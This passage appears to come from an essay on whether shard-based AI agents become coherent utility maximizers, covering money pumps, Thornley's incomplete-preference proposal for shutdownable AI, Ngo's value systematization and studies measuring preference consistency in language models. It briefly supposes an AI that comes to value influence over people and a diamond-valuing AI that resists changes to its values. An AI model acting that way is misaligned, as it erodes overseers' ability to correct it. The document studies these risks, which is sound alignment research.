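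One money pump is aimed at incomplete preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with a dollar more or less. They might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley replies that nothing in their preferences makes them do this. They can follow a rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down, so after turning down the egg, they won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this rule never requires them to act against their preferences, as long as their preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can predict their own later choices.

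Some readers thought Thornley's title unfair, because the theorems exist and do concern a kind of coherence. But the broad claim seems to be wrong. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states it more precisely, as the claim that any strategy that doesn't maximise utility has a strictly better alternative, and proves that this is false in general.

Thornley's rule also offers an answer to Wentworth and Lorell. An agent that has no preference between A and C doesn't have to refuse C. It can accept C from either starting point, without changing its preferences, if it sees that doing so works out better overall. Wentworth's committee can't do this unless a member gives up a veto, because a member that would lose by the change has a preference against it. So the two sides disagree partly about what an agent does when it has no preference. This matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using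 incomplete preferences to build AI systems that can be shut down, while Wentworth and Lorell think such systems would tend to complete their preferences.

The rule doesn't help the ticket-swapping child. After the first swap, the child has plan B and has paid 0.1. When juice comes into view, B minus the fee is worth 1.1, and going back to A is worth 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. Both are worth less than the free A ticket the child gave up, now worth 1.9, so the rule forbids every option. Thornley's proof assumes that preferences stay the same from one trade to the next, but the child's preferences change when juice comes into view.

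These results give no reason to expect coherence from action biases, which place no value on outcomes and so have no preferences for the theorems to apply to. The committee arguments also assume that members always value outcomes in the same way. Plan biases partly meet this condition, since a juice-shard always favours juice but its influence changes with the context. The arguments about vetoes and bargains apply best to subagents that are always active, keep the same goals and can make commitments, and it is doubtful that many shards meet that description.

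The child's preferences are consistent if "plan A with juice in view" and "plan A with the adult in view" count as different outcomes, because the child then never reverses a preference. It still loses 0.2 per cycle, though. So anyone who claims that an agent is coherent has to specify which differences between outcomes count.

### What negotiation would cost

Udell's *Shard Theory* treats shards and utility functions as closely related. A complete ranking of possible worlds is much too large for a brain to store, so he suggests that a brain might hold a compressed version in which each shard supplies one term. If the shards negotiated perfectly, together they would act roughly as if they were maximising a blend of these terms, within the limits of what the brain can compute.

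Pope says on AXRP that he used to hold a similar view, that shards would make every trade that benefited them and take out every useful insurance contract against future contexts. He gave it up because of the computation required. To give each shard its proper weight, the agent has to predict which contexts it will be in and work out what each shard would want in each. If 30 yes-or-no features determine which shards are active, there are about a billion possible contexts.

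Wrong predictions also lead to the wrong weights. Suppose the child expects to see juice a fraction *f* of the time and the adult the rest of the time. Averaging over contexts gives the juice-shard a weight of 1 + *f* and the sociable shard a weight of 2 − *f*. Plans A and B tie at 1.5 if *f* is 0.5, but A wins by 1.74 to 1.32 if *f* is 0.8, and B wins by 1.68 to 1.26 if *f* is 0.2. A child who misjudges *f* can therefore settle on the wrong plan, even if its shards negotiate perfectly.

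This is a good argument against perfect negotiation, but an agent could get quite close with much less work by sampling contexts. If a shard's weight is 1 in half of all contexts and 2 in the other half, a random sample of 100 contexts will usually estimate its average weight to within about 0.1. Sampling would do badly with rare but important contexts. A context that occurs once in 10,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so a shard that is active only in emergencies would probably have no influence on the result.

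An agent also doesn't need to poll its shards to escape a particular money pump. The child could notice after two or three cycles that it keeps paying for nothing, and stop. Fixing inconsistencies one at a time takes little effort, and it fits the way people correct inconsistent answers once they see them side by side. Other inconsistencies remain until they become harmful or obvious.

Pope's second objection is about what an agent would maximise if it became coherent. Filan suggested that shards might combine into sophisticated reasoning that made sure never to lose gold coins on average. Pope replied that nobody should expect this to produce a simple goal, such as having as many gold coins as possible, because a utility function that reproduced a person's considered choices would be extremely complicated. Some other supporters of shard theory expect many shard-based agents to end up maximising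 expected utility, but they consider this a fairly mild claim because the agents' existing values would determine what the utility function contains.

### Which values survive reflection

Requiring an agent to be coherent doesn't determine which values it ends up with. Fixed weights of 1.5 and 1.5 stop the child from paying to go in circles, but so do weights of 2 and 1, which always favour A over B, and weights of 1 and 2, which always favour B over A.

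One critic argues that this makes shard-based plans for AI unreliable, because once an agent starts to reflect on its conflicting shards, the outcome depends heavily on how it settles the conflicts. For example, most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could order a bombing that kills as many. Someone who noticed this might decide to care about distant victims as much as nearby ones, or decide they had cared too much about nearby ones. Reflection can also lead someone to favor the weaker feeling. A person who greatly enjoys mocking political opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may side with the unease.

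The same critic applies this to the AI that Turner hoped would come to value diamonds. To become intelligent, such an AI would have to develop many shards unrelated to diamonds, such as ones for understanding the world or using its memory well. Nothing in Turner's story shows that the diamond-shard would prevail over the others when the AI worked out what it wanted overall.

Turner answers that the AI would reject any change it expected to lead to fewer diamonds, but this covers only changes with foreseeable effects. Reflection is harder to guard against, because an agent often can't know what it will conclude until it has reflected. A cautious diamond-shard might oppose reflecting at all, but the AI would then keep its inconsistencies.

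Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes one way this could happen. An agent might learn to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only when it does good, and start lying whenever that is useful. Similarly, an AI that values appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people might come to value influence over people in general.

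Ngo thinks discussions of shards have missed the possibility that negotiation could produce a coalition that leaves some shards with almost no power. Starting out with a decent honesty-shard is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will eventually behave.

How far the process goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to keep the values one already has. Neural network training favours simple solutions in some respects, but it also changes a network only gradually, which helps to preserve what the network has already learned. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need to simplify more. Values can also become narrower. For example, an AI that values resources in general might end up valuing just money if it then trains only on tasks where money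 is the sole resource.

One objection to Ngo's account is that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no clear reason to start valuing a simpler W that summarises them. It could instead use W as a rule of thumb and check now and then that W still led to X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined for this. For example, a person with two moral rules may have no procedure for deciding what to do when the rules conflict, or even what counts as a lie. The broader value supplies that procedure.

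That reply explains why an agent would want some way to settle conflicts, but the agent could do this without adopting a broader value. The person could make an exception that gives the first rule priority in this type of case, and add more exceptions with experience, much as expert chess players do. The child could adopt a rule of keeping whichever ticket it gets first. Its choices would stop costing it money, and it would still value juice and company as it did before. Ngo agrees that his account is very speculative. It describes a real risk for agents that reflect a lot and dislike exceptions, but an agent can become coherent without systematizing its values.

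### Measuring consistency in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. They repeated each question with the events in the opposite order and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one event to the other.

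They then fitted a utility to each event. In their statistical model, the utility of event *x* varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), which gives

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the language model should prefer the first event 84% of the time.

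More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three events formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C and C to A) was below 1%. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

The low rate of cycles is striking, but it describes answers to questions, and a model may act differently from how it answers. Averaging answers across contexts can also hide incoherence. Suppose a researcher asks the ticket-swapping child about its plans, half the time with juice in view and half the time with the adult in view. The child always prefers C to A and C to B, and it prefers A to B exactly half the time. The combined answers contain no cycles and perfectly fit a single set of utilities, with C highest and A and B equal, even though the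 same child pays 0.2 to go in a circle. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, which is a good way to remove a bias that nobody would call a value. A study of shards would also have to vary the contexts that might activate different shards and examine the answers in each context separately.

#### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the inconsistencies that remain are just noise. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of items within four sets of 50. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of each question and presented the items in both orders.

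The researchers also tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, the condition requires it to pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. A single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item always satisfies this. The models violated it by more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

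Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. Mixing them can produce a cycle. If a model uses the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y equally often, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each two-thirds of the time. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new answers better than one with a single ranking. On the self-driving car dilemmas, the answers of DeepSeek-R1 14B looked like a mixture of 4.89 rankings, those of human participants like a mixture of 2.57, and those of Gemma 4 31B like a single ranking (1.00).

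This sounds a lot like shards, but the same method also found multiple rankings on questions of fact, including 4.86 rankings of cities by population for OLMo 3 7B. A model presumably doesn't have five sets of values about the size of cities, so at least some of these rankings must reflect guesswork or patchy knowledge. The highest counts are also the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five. Chawla and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing the models' behaviour and making no claim about mechanisms.

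Chawla and colleagues present their result as a challenge to studies like that of Mazeika and colleagues, which assume one underlying ranking. The challenge is only partial, because their test assumes equal noise on every item, while Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ. If X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 9, the formula gives X over Y 84% of the time, Y over Z 63% and X over Z only 74%. These preferences violate the stricter condition even though they come from a single ranking. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because whichever event has the higher average is always chosen more than half the time. The two studies also used different questions and different models, and Chawla and colleagues' models were fairly small, so both results could be right.

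#### Decisive answers and consistent errors

Measuring completeness is harder still. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as decisiveness and find that larger models give firmer answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a completeness index that measures how likely a model is to choose one of the options offered rather than answer with something else. Neither measure would detect the incomplete preferences of the pizza committee, which always answers, and answers firmly if it already has a pizza. To detect them, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice, as in the coin example.

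Another approach looks at mistakes. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between answers. One measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers +1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise. Its average answer is 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.75, which makes its incoherence 75%. This measure has been used to examine the idea that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent, so that their failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

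Averaging made the ticket-swapping child look more coherent than it was, but it can also make an agent look less coherent than it is. Suppose an agent answers +1 whenever juice is in view and −1 whenever the adult is. If each happens half the time, all of its error is variance, and it scores 100% for incoherence. Within each context, though, it makes the same mistake every time, so its error there is all bias. A researcher could distinguish these reliable biases from random error by measuring how much of the variance remains when the context stays the same.

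### What consistent choices leave open

If a model ranked all 500 of Mazeika and colleagues' events without a cycle, that would rule out shards whose conflicts would show up in those particular questions. But three different arrangements would each produce such a ranking. Training might have given the model a stored score for each kind of event, which it looks up without planning. The model might have plan biases whose weights are the same in every context. Or it might contain subagents that agreed on a common ranking earlier and have kept to it.

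Mazeika and colleagues also report that models represent utilities internally. These could reflect a single goal, but they could also come from several shards adding their bids to a common total, because that total would be a single number for each option and would look just like a utility. A researcher who found such a number would still have to trace where it came from.

Changing the agent's expectations would reveal more. Suppose the child gives A and B equal scores, then learns that juice will be in view 80% of the time. If the tie came from a fixed utility for each outcome, it should remain. If it came from a bargain between shards over the contexts they expected, the scores should move toward 1.74 for A and 1.32 for B, because the juice-shard could now bargain for more. But a single planner that averages its biases over expected contexts would adjust the scores in the same way. To distinguish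 that planner from a bargain between subagents, researchers would need to change what each shard relies on inside the network, as in the proposed experiment with cheese and coins.
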